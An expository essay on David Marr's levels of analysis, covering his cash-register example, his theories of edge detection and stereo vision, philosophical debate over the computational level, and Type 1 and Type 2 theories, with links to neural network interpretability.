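# Marr's Levels of Analysis, from Computational Vision to Neural Network Interpretability

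## Marr's three levels and the networks they are now applied to

David Marr (1945–1980) was a British neuroscientist who spent his last years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he studied human and machine vision. He held that understanding a system that processes information, such as a brain, a computer or a cash register, requires explaining what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Cognitive scientists call these three kinds of explanation Marr's levels of analysis. Researchers who study the internal workings of trained neural networks have adopted the same levels to describe how much of a network they understand.

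Marr gave the standard statement of the three levels in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, which was published in 1982, after his death. The top level, the computational level, covers the goal of the computation, why that goal is appropriate, and the logic of the strategy for reaching it. An account of these is a computational theory. The algorithmic level, below it, covers how the system represents its input and output, and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that turns the input into the output. The implementational level, at the bottom, covers how physical parts realise the representation and the algorithm.

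### The cash register

Marr explained all this with the cash register at a supermarket checkout. What the register computes is addition, an operation that takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7. Why addition, though, and not multiplication? The answer lies in what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Write a ∘ b for whatever the register does to combine two prices a and b. Marr listed four requirements:

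- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something: a ∘ 0 = a.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not change the bill: a ∘ b = b ∘ a.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not change the total: (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c).
- Returning an item for a refund cancels its price: a ∘ (−a) = 0.

Multiplication fails these conditions because a four-dollar item bought with nothing else would cost 4 × 0, or zero dollars. Marr goes further and calls it a mathematical theorem that the conditions define addition, which is therefore the right operation for the register to perform.

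Taken literally, the claim is a little too strong. A register that starts again from zero whenever the total reaches 100 dollars would meet all four requirements, but it would charge 30 dollars for a 60-dollar coat and a 70-dollar pair of shoes. If prices come in whole cents, the claim holds once we also require that swapping an item for a more expensive one raises the bill. Combining totals with a one-cent item must then keep the totals in order, and the refund rule guarantees that every total can be reached this way. Since combining 0 with the one-cent item gives 1, combining any total with it must give the next total up. Larger prices repeat this step, so the result is always the ordinary sum.

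Marr's point still holds after the repair. Each requirement is a fact about buying and selling, not about digits, wheels or transistors, so one can settle what the register ought to compute, and why, before opening it. Commentators disagree about what else belongs at this level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most have focused on the "what" and neglected the "why".

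The theory of addition does not specify how to write the numbers down. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does this. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, which make explicit that the number is three tens and seven ones. In Roman numerals it is XXXVII, and in binary it is 100101, or 32 + 4 + 1. Each notation makes some facts about a number easy to see and others harder. For example, powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, but powers of two are easier to recognize in binary.

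The representation also constrains the algorithm. To add 37 and 25 in Arabic numerals, one starts with the right-hand column, where 7 and 5 make 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The next column gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the sum is 62. Roman numerals have no such columns, so the procedure has to be different. One pools the symbols of XXXVII and XXV, which gives five Xs, two Vs and two Is, then trades the two Vs for another X and five of the Xs for an L. The result is LXII, or 62. The same notation can also allow more than one algorithm. In Arabic numerals, one could instead count up from 37 twenty-five times, which is slow but doesn't require remembering what 7 and 5 make.

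The remaining level is the hardware, and the same algorithm can run on different kinds. Marr pointed out that a child who adds from right to left with a pencil, carrying where necessary, may be following the same algorithm as the transistors in the cash register. In *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), the philosopher Ron McClamrock gives two ways of building the register. Its digits may be positions of a metal wheel with ten notches or electrical states of a digital circuit. A carry can be a tooth that nudges the neighbouring wheel as the first one passes from nine to zero, while in the circuit it is a voltage on a wire. Marr's favourite odd example was a machine that two computer scientists had built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children, to run the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

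Marr called the levels loosely coupled. For example, an algorithm can suit one kind of hardware better than another. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas the computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as logic gates (the elementary switching circuits). Procedures that do many things at once are therefore easy for a brain but were awkward for those machines.

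He also thought that a phenomenon may need explaining at one level and hardly at all at another. The physical mechanisms of the eye mostly explain the afterimage one sees after staring at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network of nerve cells with two stable states must be involved, but a full explanation must also include the fact that the flat drawing fits two solid objects equally well.

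### Feathers and flight

Marr gave the computational level priority, although the algorithm and the hardware are easier to study by experiment. In his best-known argument for this, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, he compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Feathers and the different shapes of wings make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He applied the comparison to cells in the retina, each of which responds to light in a small patch of the scene, called its receptive field. One can learn how such a cell behaves from the wiring, but explaining why its receptive field is circular, with one region that excites the cell and another that inhibits it, requires some mathematics about what the cell's response is useful for.

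The comparison came out of Marr's disappointment with earlier work, including his own. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, in which each large output cell can learn to recognise more than 200 patterns. He later decided that even if the theory was correct, it did little to explain movement, because no one could use it to program a mechanical arm. He had the same doubt about other researchers' discoveries of cells in the visual cortex. Some of these cells responded to the sight of a hand, which was striking, but finding such a cell "certainly did not allow us to program one".

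This is a demanding test, but Marr still considered feathers and neurons relevant to the explanation. He wrote that the computational level complements the other two and does not replace them. The analogy between flight and vision is also imperfect. Engineers have developed aerodynamics without studying birds, but no comparable science of vision existed, and Marr's programme was largely an attempt to create one.

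### From four levels to three

Marr's three levels grew out of research on flies. Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio, working in Tübingen, had studied how the housefly steers by sight, including a reflex that makes it land whenever the scene ahead expands fast enough. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalls that they distinguished single cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. In the spring of 1976 Poggio discussed this at length with Marr, who insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The change matters because a computational theory must go beyond recording behaviour and explain why it suits the task.

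The first published version of Marr's framework, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), had four levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the commitment of the algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the realisation of those mechanisms in hardware. Marr's working paper from the same summer, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), gives transistors and synapses as examples of hardware, and adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms.

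Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The mathematics of the transform is the same however one computes it. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates will compute the transform optically, in parallel. So the problem determines the computation, the available hardware largely determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both.

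Later statements of the framework have three levels, in effect merging mechanisms and hardware into implementation. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, listed the three and added that they are "not hard and fast divisions". He also noted that Herbert Simon and Leon Harmon had proposed similar ideas earlier. Three decades later, Poggio thought any complete list of levels was somewhat arbitrary, and proposed adding learning and evolution above the computational level.

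### Levels of analysis and levels of organisation

Marr's levels are levels of analysis, as Bechtel and Shagrir stress. They are different questions about the same thing. Biologists often use "level" for size, to describe levels of organisation. A brain has areas, the areas contain circuits, and the circuits contain cells, so each thing is made up of the things on the level below. Marr's levels are not related in this way, because the computational level is not a larger object that contains the algorithm as a part.

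One can therefore ask all of Marr's questions about a part of any size. For example, one circuit inside an electronic register adds a single column of binary digits. It receives two digits and a carry, and it outputs one digit and a new carry. It computes this function because column-by-column addition requires it. Its procedure is to output the digit 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and a carry of 1 when at least two of them are. Transistors implement this procedure. In an analysis of the whole register, the same circuit is part of the implementation.

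Some philosophers think Marr himself lost sight of this. The blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* calls his distinction "a mess" because brains and computers have many nested levels of parts, and questions of function and implementation arise at each. McClamrock makes a similar complaint more sympathetically. He argues that moving down from Marr's top level conflates two separate steps: breaking a system into smaller parts, and ceasing to describe the parts by their role in the whole. He would keep Marr's questions but drop the idea that a system has exactly three layers. The number of layers has to be found case by case, and an algorithm may well be implemented by another program rather than a physical device.

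That proposal seems right, and it avoids some pointless disputes. McClamrock's example is a 1985 exchange over early neural network models of the mind. Donald Broadbent argued that the standard theories in psychology described the algorithms and that James McClelland and David Rumelhart's networks merely implemented them. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their networks were themselves at the algorithmic level. If algorithms can nest inside one another, both sides could be right.

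### Networks, features and circuits

From here on, "neural network" means a mathematical function built from many small units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result. In many networks, it passes on zero if the sum is negative. The weights stay fixed after training. The numbers the units pass on are called activations, and they change with each input, such as an image or a sentence.

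A network's weights usually start as random numbers, and training then adjusts them in many small steps to improve some quantity, called the training objective. For a language model, this may be accuracy in predicting the next word of a text; for an image classifier, it may be accuracy in naming what a photograph shows. People choose the objective, the training data and the layout of the units, but training determines the procedure that the finished network follows, and people may have no idea what that procedure is.

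The builders of older vision programs decided what the program should measure in an image, such as a histogram of edge directions, which records how much of the edge in a patch runs each way. Such a measurement is called a hand-designed feature. A learned feature is a property of the input that a trained network has come to represent without anyone specifying it, such as the presence of fur or the fact that a text is in French. Sometimes the activation of one unit tracks the property, but more often the property corresponds to a direction. If the activations in a layer are treated as the coordinates of a point, the strength of the feature is how far the point lies along a certain line, and many units contribute to it.

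A circuit is a set of such features or network components, with the weights between them, that performs an identifiable operation. In a toy example, one unit has activation 1 when there is a vertical stroke at a particular place in the image, and another does the same for a horizontal stroke at that place. Both feed a third unit with weights of 1, and the third unit's constant is −1.5. With one stroke present, the sum is −0.5, so the third unit outputs zero. With both present, the sum is 0.5, so the unit is active. The three units and their weights form a circuit that detects crossing strokes.

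Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding its features and circuits. Researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, and they can change any of them and run the network again. Marr's colleagues in physiology had no such access to the brain, but access alone is not enough to understand a system. Marr remarked that someone who recorded from single elements inside an ordinary computer would be unlikely to discern what any of them was doing.

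Suppose, however, that the researchers do find the stroke detector inside a network trained to name objects in photographs. They know which units take part, what each one responds to, and how the weights combine the responses. They could rebuild the circuit in another program, so in one sense it passes the test that the hand cells failed. But they may still be unable to explain why detecting crossing strokes is useful for naming objects, or what about photographs of objects makes this a good method. This leaves open which of Marr's questions a finding about a circuit answers.

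## What a computational theory contains: Marr on edges and stereo vision

Marr's theories of vision supply the kind of explanation that is missing for the stroke detector. He developed two in enough detail to follow step by step, one about finding edges in an image and the other about judging depth from the small differences between the two eyes' views. In each, he starts with facts about light and surfaces, uses them to work out what a visual system should compute, and then gives a procedure for computing it.

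### Edges

A digital image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one small square, or pixel. A single brightness value reveals little about the scene, since a white shirt in deep shade can send less light to the eye than a black one in the sun. Changes in brightness are more useful. In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and his student Ellen Hildreth (1980) traced them to changes in the illumination, as at the border of a shadow, in the surface's distance from the viewer or the way it faces, and in how much light it reflects, as where ink meets paper. A viewer needs to know about all of these, so the theory makes finding changes in brightness the first task of vision.

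Suppose a row of six pixels has brightnesses 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10. Subtracting each number from the next gives 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, which peaks at the edge. Repeating the subtraction on these differences gives 0, 10, −10, 0, which changes from positive to negative where the dark pixels meet the bright ones. Marr called such a sign change a zero-crossing. In a continuous image, the first and second derivatives of brightness replace the first and second differences.

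Real images are messier. Suppose a fine texture makes every second pixel slightly brighter, so that a row with an edge of the same height reads 0, 2, 0, 2, 10, 12, 10, 12. The second differences are −4, 4, 6, −6, −4, 4. They change sign three times, and only the middle change is at the edge. Blurring the row first removes the other two. If we replace each pixel by an average in which the pixel counts twice and each neighbour once, the six inner pixels become 1, 1, 3.5, 8.5, 11, 11. Their second differences are 2.5, 2.5, −2.5, −2.5, which change sign only at the edge.

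The texture may also be worth finding if it is the weave of a coat. A soft shadow can spread over so many pixels that neighbouring pixels barely differ. No single amount of blurring suits every case, so Marr and Hildreth blur the image by several amounts and look for changes separately in each copy.

They blurred with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve, because it best reconciles two conflicting requirements. The filter should pass a narrow range of spatial frequencies, so that only changes of roughly one scale remain. It should also average only over nearby points, because the causes of brightness changes are local. Apart from the occasional diffraction pattern, the visible world consists of things like creases, scratches and shadows, each in its own place, rather than ripples across the whole scene. The narrower a filter's range of frequencies, the wider it must spread in space, and the product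 of the two spreads has a fixed minimum that only the Gaussian reaches.

Marr and Hildreth showed the effects of failing either requirement. A filter with a strictly limited range of frequencies produced echoes (extra zero-crossings beside strong edges) at places where nothing in the scene had changed. A filter with an abrupt cut-off in space found too few zero-crossings because it averaged out changes over a wider range of scales. The argument for using a Gaussian specifically is somewhat weaker than the argument for using some compact, smooth filter. It depends on measuring the filter's spread in space and in frequency by variance, and the physical properties of scratches and shadows don't require that measure.

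It remains to take the second derivative. An image has two dimensions, and a derivative taken along one direction misses edges that run along it. One could use several filters for different directions, but that multiplies the work. The Laplacian, written ∇², adds the second derivatives along the horizontal and vertical axes, and the result is the same however one rotates the image. Blurring and then applying the Laplacian is mathematically equivalent to applying a single filter, the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

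∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the centre of the filter, and σ sets the amount of blurring. The filter is negative out to r = σ√2 and positive beyond that, like an upside-down Mexican hat. To apply it, one centres it on a pixel, multiplies the brightness of each pixel it covers by the filter's value there, and adds the products. The positive and negative parts balance, so a uniform patch gives zero. After repeating this for every pixel, one marks the places where the results change sign.

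The Laplacian shortcut puts the zero-crossing in the right place only if brightness varies steadily along the edge. If the brightness varies irregularly, the zero-crossing can shift to one side. Marr and Hildreth argued that blurred images satisfy this condition closely enough.

The last step is to combine the results at different scales. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, avoided the word "edge" until this point because it implies something about the physical world and so needs justification. Mathematically, zero-crossings from a broad filter and a narrow one need not coincide. But if the causes of brightness changes are local, a single cause should produce zero-crossings at the same place across a range of filter sizes. Marr therefore assumed the converse, that zero-crossings which coincide across neighbouring sizes have a single physical cause. If they don't coincide, either the broad filter has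 averaged several changes together, as it would with the two sides of a thin bar, or there are separate causes, such as a shadow falling across a painted line.

A picture of Abraham Lincoln made of large uniform squares illustrates the assumption. Lincoln is hard to see without squinting, even though a broad filter detects the face well. Marr argued that the borders of the squares account for everything the broad filter detects, so the visual system does not treat the face as separate from them. When Leon Harmon and Bela Julesz removed the intermediate frequencies from the picture, the coarse and fine zero-crossings were no longer related, and viewers saw Lincoln behind a grid.

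Marr thought that anyone studying retinal cells would need this mathematics. The cells' receptive fields have nearly the shape of the ∇²G filter or its negative. On Marr's account, the centre and surround oppose each other to take a second derivative, and the field is circular because one filter without a preferred direction can replace many directional ones.

### The matching problem in stereo vision

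Because the eyes are a few centimetres apart, an object's image falls at a slightly different position in each. Once a visual system has measured this difference, called disparity, it can calculate the object's distance by trigonometry. The hard part is determining which point in one image corresponds to which point in the other.

Julesz had shown how hard this matching could be with random-dot stereograms. Each is a pair of pictures made up only of random dots. When each eye views one picture, a shape such as a square stands out in depth. Neither picture alone shows the square, so the viewer cannot be recognising it in each picture and then comparing the two. Even four identical dots in each eye allow 16 possible pairings, of which 12 are wrong.

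Suppose the dots are at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in both images. Pairing each dot with the one at the same position puts all four at the same distance. Pairing them in reverse order (1 with 4, 2 with 3, 3 with 2 and 4 with 1) also uses every dot once, but puts them in a line receding from the viewer. People always see the row at one distance. The images alone do not rule out the second pairing, so ruling it out requires further information.

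Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, found that information in two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface has only one position at a time. And matter forms cohesive objects, whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In *Vision*, Marr turned these facts into three rules for matching:

- Compatibility: two items can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both. In a stereogram, black dots match only black dots.
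- Uniqueness: an item in one image almost always matches at most one item in the other. The exception is when two markings lie on a single line of sight for one eye but are separately visible to the other.
- Continuity: disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because the boundaries of objects take up only a small part of an image.

The same facts restrict what a system should try to match. Marr and Poggio's example was a goldfish in a bowl. A single pixel may contain light from both the glass and the fish. Its brightness then has no single position in space, so the uniqueness rule doesn't apply to it. A sharp change in brightness usually belongs to just one thing, such as the fish, the glass or a reflection, so it has one position. The theory of stereo therefore needs something like the theory of edges.

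Marr insisted on showing that the rules determine the correct answer, because plausible rules could still allow several. He sketched a proof for white surfaces covered in random black dots. Let v be the fraction of positions that are black. If we shift one image by the correct disparity and lay it over the other, every black dot lands on its partner, so the density of matches is v. At any other disparity, black dots coincide only by chance, with density v². If v is 0.1, a patch of 400 positions has about 40 matches at the correct disparity and about 4 at each wrong one. If the disparity stays nearly constant over a patch large enough to make this difference clear, the rules allow only one solution. The real surface satisfies the rules, so it must be that solution.

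Marr admitted that he had left out various subtleties. The proof also covers only surfaces that are smooth over sizeable patches, so it doesn't apply to a hedge or a tangle of wire. But it connects a procedure that manipulates dots to the actual distances of surfaces, which showing that the procedure works on some examples would not do.

Marr thought the theory explained why rival proposals failed. In 1975 Dev published a stereo network in which possible matches competed if they lay in the same direction from the viewer. This assumes that each direction meets only one surface, but a person looking into a shallow lake can see both the water's surface and the bottom in the same direction. The correct assumption is that each marking lies on only one surface. Marr concluded that without a correct computational theory the algorithm will almost certainly be wrong. Julesz's model of magnets joined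 by springs, which Marr included in his survey, is a partial exception. It satisfied both uniqueness and continuity, although Julesz had not derived them from an analysis of the problem.

### Two algorithms for one theory

Marr and Poggio's 1976 algorithm is a network with one cell for every possible match. C(x, y, d) is 1 if the network currently accepts a match at image position (x, y) with disparity d, and 0 otherwise. All compatible matches start at 1. The network then repeatedly updates every cell at once:

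Cₙ₊₁(x, y, d) = T[ΣS Cₙ − ε ΣO Cₙ + C₀(x, y, d)]

ΣS Cₙ is the number of active cells in S, a neighbourhood of positions with the same disparity. These cells raise the match's total, which implements continuity. ΣO Cₙ is the number of active cells in O, the other matches along the same line of sight from either eye. They lower the total, which implements uniqueness, and the constant ε sets by how much. C₀ is the cell's starting value, and T gives 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

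For a small example, suppose that one row of the left image has black dots at positions 1, 2 and 4, and that the right image has the same dots shifted by one, at 2, 3 and 5. There are nine possible matches, with these disparities:

| | Right dot at 2 | Right dot at 3 | Right dot at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left dot at 1** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Left dot at 2** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Left dot at 4** | −2 | −1 | 1 |

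Matches in the same row or column of the table share a dot, so they compete, while matches with equal disparities support one another. Let ε and the threshold both be 0.5. Each match on the diagonal has two supporters and four competitors, so its total is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and it stays in. Every other match has no supporters and four competitors, so its total is 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, and it drops out. In the next round, the correct matches have no competitors left, so their totals rise to 3. The others have totals of 0 and stay out, so the network has settled.

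In a larger stereogram, some wrong matches support one another by chance, so the network needs more rounds. A published example with half the positions black took 14 rounds. Marr and Poggio called the algorithm cooperative because global order emerges from many local interactions.

Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, proposed a quite different procedure, which largely avoids wrong matches in the first place. In the simplified form that Marr later described, it works as follows:

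1. Apply ∇²G filters of several sizes to both images and mark the zero-crossings.
2. For the coarsest filter, match zero-crossings that have the same sign and similar orientations, looking only within a limited range of disparities.
3. Use the rough disparities to bring the images into closer alignment, by turning the eyes inwards or outwards, and repeat the matching with a finer filter.
4. Store the results in a memory that records the distance and orientation of each visible surface. Marr called this memory the 2½-D sketch.

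The matching algorithm works because the zero-crossings of a filtered image are rarely close together. If the image were a pure wave, zero-crossings of the same sign would be one wavelength apart, so a search over less than that distance could find only one candidate. In ordinary images the spacing varies. If w is the width of the filter's central region, the chance of finding another zero-crossing of the same sign within a distance w of a given one is about 5%, and within 2w it is about 50%. A search that extends w/2 to each side therefore finds the correct match as the only candidate about 95% of the time. Extending the search to w on each side doubles the range but leaves up to half the zero-crossings with two candidates. When there are two, the algorithm selects the one whose disparity has the same sign as that of the neighbouring matches.

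A program by Eric Grimson, another of Marr's students, ran this procedure on a stereogram in which the central square had a disparity of 12 pixels. The filters had widths of 35, 17 and 9 pixels. The finest filter could not have matched the square by itself, because its search covered only 9 pixels to either side, but the coarser filters had already narrowed down where to search. Fewer than 0.1% of the final matches were wrong, and all of those were at the border of the square.

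Both procedures depend on the same facts about surfaces but use them differently. The cooperative network enforces continuity through support between cells. The coarse-to-fine algorithm uses continuity to check its matches. If the surface lies within the range of the search, nearly every zero-crossing has a match. Otherwise only about 70% do, by chance, and the algorithm rejects the result. It doesn't test for uniqueness in this way, and accepts any match that is the only candidate from either eye.

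The two algorithms don't always give the same output, even though Marr presented them as algorithms for the same process. Oliver Braddick made stereograms in which each dot in one image had two possible partners in the other. People see two planes of dots, one behind the other, and Grimson's program also finds two planes. The cooperative network could not settle on that answer, because matching one dot to two partners violates uniqueness. The algorithms should agree where the physical assumptions hold, and two real surfaces would almost never produce Braddick's pattern.

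### The theories as accounts of human vision

The cooperative algorithm did badly as a model of human stereo vision. Marr and Poggio had left open whether the brain used it, and in 1979 they listed findings that it did not explain. Eye movements seem to be important for people, but the network does not need them. Some people can still see depth when one image is 15% larger than the other, or badly out of focus. The network also needs many finely tuned groups of disparity-sensitive cells, but physiologists had reported roughly three, for points nearer than, farther than, and close to the distance at which the eyes converge.

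An experiment by Derek Fender and Julesz had originally motivated the idea of a cooperative process. Once viewers had fused two images, the experimenters could pull the images about two degrees apart before the fusion broke. Cooperative networks also tend to stay in a settled state. But people could establish fusion only at disparities under about a third of a degree, so Marr came to think that the persistence was due to a memory of the result rather than the matching itself. He also estimated that four rounds of updating would take nerve cells about 200 milliseconds, which he considered too slow, though he did not find this argument compelling. Some cooperation may still be involved, because Julesz and Jih-Jie Chang found that a few unambiguous dots can determine how people interpret a large ambiguous region.

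The coarse-to-fine theory made a better prediction. Experiments on detecting faint patterns, which don't involve stereo, give estimates of the widths of the filters in human vision. The theory implies that these widths determine the largest disparity people can fuse without moving their eyes. For the centre of the visual field, the predicted limits ran from 3 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) for the smallest filter to perhaps 20 for the largest. Marr judged that the measured limits agreed quite well with these predictions. They had the right order of magnitude, but they varied considerably with the kind of image, and he had only hints that the limit grew with the coarseness of the pattern, as the theory requires.

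The theory also left some findings unexplained. Differences in texture can guide eye movements in stereo vision, which suggests that the brain uses richer descriptions than zero-crossings. Marr suspected that it used a combination of the two. *Computational Experiments with a Feature Based Stereo Algorithm* (Grimson, 1984) describes refinements to the model suggested by psychophysical experiments, and further changes to the algorithm that followed trials on natural images, especially aerial photographs.

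The evidence on edges was also mixed. Recordings from cells in the retina and in the next stage of the visual pathway resemble the output of a ∇²G filter for an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar. This supports the idea that the visual system filters the image this way, but doesn't show whether the brain then finds zero-crossings. Marr and Hildreth proposed that cells in the visual cortex called simple cells find them by combining neighbouring inputs of opposite kinds. Poggio wrote in 1981 that experiments to confirm or refute that the brain finds zero-crossings were critically important, and that no one had yet analysed any part of the visual system at all three levels.

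In a 2009 foreword to a reprint of Marr's book, Shimon Ullman, who had worked with Marr, wrote that physiologists still often described the first visual area of the cortex as a bank of oriented filters, although many suspected that it provided a richer description of the image, as Marr had proposed. Signals from higher areas seemed to affect this area more than Marr had allowed for. He wrote that a full understanding of what the early visual areas compute was "almost as elusive as it was thirty years ago". The work on edges had more success in engineering, where it contributed to the widely used Canny edge detector.

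This record provides more evidence about the algorithms than about the computational theories. The cooperative network failed as a model of human vision, but this did not count against uniqueness and continuity, which Marr and Poggio built into another algorithm. The levels are supposed to work this way, but it also makes a computational theory hard to refute by studying a brain. A clear counterexample would have to be a kind of scene in which people judge depth correctly even though the theory's physical assumptions are false.

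### What belongs to the computational level

Philosophers disagree about how much of this material belongs to the computational level. Bechtel and Shagrir survey the main positions, and stereo vision is a good case for comparing them.

Nearly everything in Marr's computational theory of stereo vision goes beyond a description of the task, which is to receive two images and deliver the distances of visible surfaces. Many commentators think the computational level only describes the ability to be explained, and that the algorithm and the hardware explain it. This view usefully keeps the description of an ability separate from theories about it. But Dev's network was meant to perform the same task as Marr's theory describes, so a description of the task cannot reveal what was wrong with the network.

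On Frances Egan's more demanding view, as Bechtel and Shagrir describe it, the computational level is an explanatory formal theory that mainly specifies the mathematical function the system computes. For edges, this function would be the ∇²G filter followed by the marking of sign changes. For stereo, it would be the assignment of disparities that satisfies the three rules. Such a theory does explain something, because the comparison of v with v², which is pure mathematics, shows why the rules lead to a single answer.

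Random-dot stereograms are perhaps the best evidence for this position. The viewer sees a square in depth, but the paper is flat, so the assumption of a real surface at that distance is false. The visual system evidently carries out the same computation anyway. It therefore seems reasonable to describe the computation without mentioning surfaces, and to treat its usefulness in a world of solid objects separately.

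Bechtel and Shagrir hold that the fit between the function and the environment is part of the computational level. In their interpretation, the function is appropriate because it preserves a relation that exists in the world. Sharp changes in reflected light often occur along the boundaries of objects, so a visual system should compute derivatives rather than some other function. Their clearest example is a group of brainstem cells that controls the position of the eyes. The cells receive signals about the eye's velocity and integrate them over time, because the integral of velocity is the change in position. An eye that turns at 50 degrees per second for a tenth of a second moves 5 degrees.

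Stereo fits this view well. Each item gets one disparity because each surface point has one position, and disparities vary smoothly because most surfaces do. The view also makes sense of Braddick's stereograms. The cooperative and coarse-to-fine algorithms give different answers for those patterns, so in purely mathematical terms they compute different functions. A defender of Egan's position could reply that both approximate one function over a restricted set of images, but that set is chosen because real surfaces produce such images, so the reply still depends on facts about the environment.

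Bechtel and Shagrir's reading of what Marr meant has the better evidence, although they acknowledge that he never wrote explicitly about shared structure. After stating the assumption that a match satisfying the three rules is physically correct, Marr wrote that isolating this assumption and establishing its validity was "precisely what I mean by the computational theory of a process". Marr's usage doesn't settle what other researchers should look for.

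Much of the later argument about neural networks depends on what a computational-level account has to include. If it only states the task, then the builders of a language model have one as soon as they decide to train it to predict the next word. If it states a mathematical function, researchers could get one by working out a formula for what a circuit in the network computes. The complaint that researchers still do not know why a network's computation suits its task is a complaint about Marr's top level only if that level includes the environment. For a language model, the environment would be the text it has to predict and whatever makes that text predictable.

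The environmental reading also makes the strongest assumptions about the world. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic in supposing that the relevant physical constraints are always apparent to the researcher. Patricia Kitcher (1988), in *Marr's Computational Theory of Vision*, asked what vision must be like for his project to succeed. One requirement is surely that there are facts about the world, few enough to write down, that explain why the computation works. Edge detection and stereo vision meet this requirement because surfaces are mostly smooth and a scratch stays in one place. It is much less obvious what the corresponding facts would be for recognising a face.

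## Problems that may have no short theory: Marr's Type 1 and Type 2

Marr did not think every problem has a theory as tidy as the one for stereo vision. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1977), an essay about what the young field should count as a result, he distinguished two types of solution to an information-processing problem.

A Type 1 theory states what to compute, and why, independently of any algorithm. The Fourier transform has one, because its mathematics is the same however one computes it. Once someone has found such a theory, nobody needs to find it again, and Marr thought this made progress possible. He also classed his theory of stereo vision as Type 1.

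A problem has a Type 2 theory when many processes solve it by acting together and their interaction "is its own simplest description". One can still state the task and describe each process, but no shorter account explains why the whole works, because anything it left out would matter.

Marr described a spectrum between these extremes. In physics, we can often study one influence at a time. Electrical forces, for example, normally don't depend on gravity. In other processes, several influences act at once and matter about equally. A single theory can contain both types. Marr and Keith Nishihara had proposed that the visual system represents shapes as something like stick figures, which Marr considered a Type 1 theory. But the system also has to derive the stick figure from an image, and some of the steps looked to him "intractably of Type 2".

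### The goal of chess

Naming a task is not a Type 1 theory of it. Marr's example was chess, where "take the opponent's king" defines the goal but hardly characterises the problem of achieving it. In a footnote he considered a more serious candidate, exhaustive search, which follows every possible line of play to its end and chooses a move that leads to the best result the opponent cannot prevent. This solves chess in principle, but Marr thought the interesting part was the pieces of computation that people apply to the game. He wanted a fairly general theory, a demonstration that it applies to some class of chess games, and evidence that people play games in that class.

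Marr's theory of stereo vision had roughly this form, with a proof for one class of surfaces. But he gave no general test for when a theory is adequate. He compared the judgement to deciding whether a mathematical result is a substantial new theorem, and was content to leave the basis for that judgement unspecified. So two researchers could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether they have a computational theory of it.

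### Texture, figure and ground, and grammar

Julesz, who invented the random-dot stereogram, had also proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in their first- or second-order statistics. First-order statistics record how often each brightness occurs. Second-order statistics record how often two points, a given distance and direction apart, have a given pair of brightnesses. Suppose one row of pixels repeats black, white and another repeats black, black, white, white. Half the pixels in each row are black, so the first-order statistics are the same. The second-order statistics differ, because neighbouring pixels always have different colours in the first row but only half the time in the second.

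Marr called this rule a clean Type 1 theory, but it was too simple. Julesz found textures with different second-order statistics that people cannot tell apart. This doesn't contradict the rule, which requires such a difference for telling textures apart but doesn't guarantee that people will see it. It does leave open which differences people can see. Marr proposed that the visual system groups the edges and other marks it finds in an image, then compares simple statistics of the results. In his account, there were many grouping processes, with messy details and seemingly arbitrary preferences, such as for vertical or horizontal arrangements. He gave this as a clear example of a Type 2 theory and thought one should not be too distressed by the mess.

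Marr suspected that separating a figure from its background was also a Type 2 problem, a mixture of several subproblems. The knowledge it requires ultimately comes from the cohesion and continuity of matter, which also support the theory of stereo vision. These facts reduce to three short rules for stereo, but Marr thought that for figure and ground, evolution had turned them into many separate facts about images, which researchers would have to sort out one by one. Simple facts about the world therefore don't guarantee a simple theory of every process that uses them.

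English syntax was a more provocative example. Early in the essay, Marr wrote that Noam Chomsky's theory of syntactic competence, meaning what speakers know about their grammar, was precisely what he meant by a computational theory. Later he doubted that such a theory exists. A speaker must turn a structure with several dimensions into a single string of words, and the listener must rebuild a rough copy of it. Marr raised the possibility that the rules of syntax might just be useful conventions for doing this. An abstract grammar would then only approximate what people do, just as Julesz's rule approximates texture vision, and the processes themselves would be the only theory.

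### When to accept a Type 2 theory

Marr thought the main difficulty was that, until someone finds a Type 1 theory for a problem, we can't be quite sure whether one exists. Failing to find one doesn't show that there is none.

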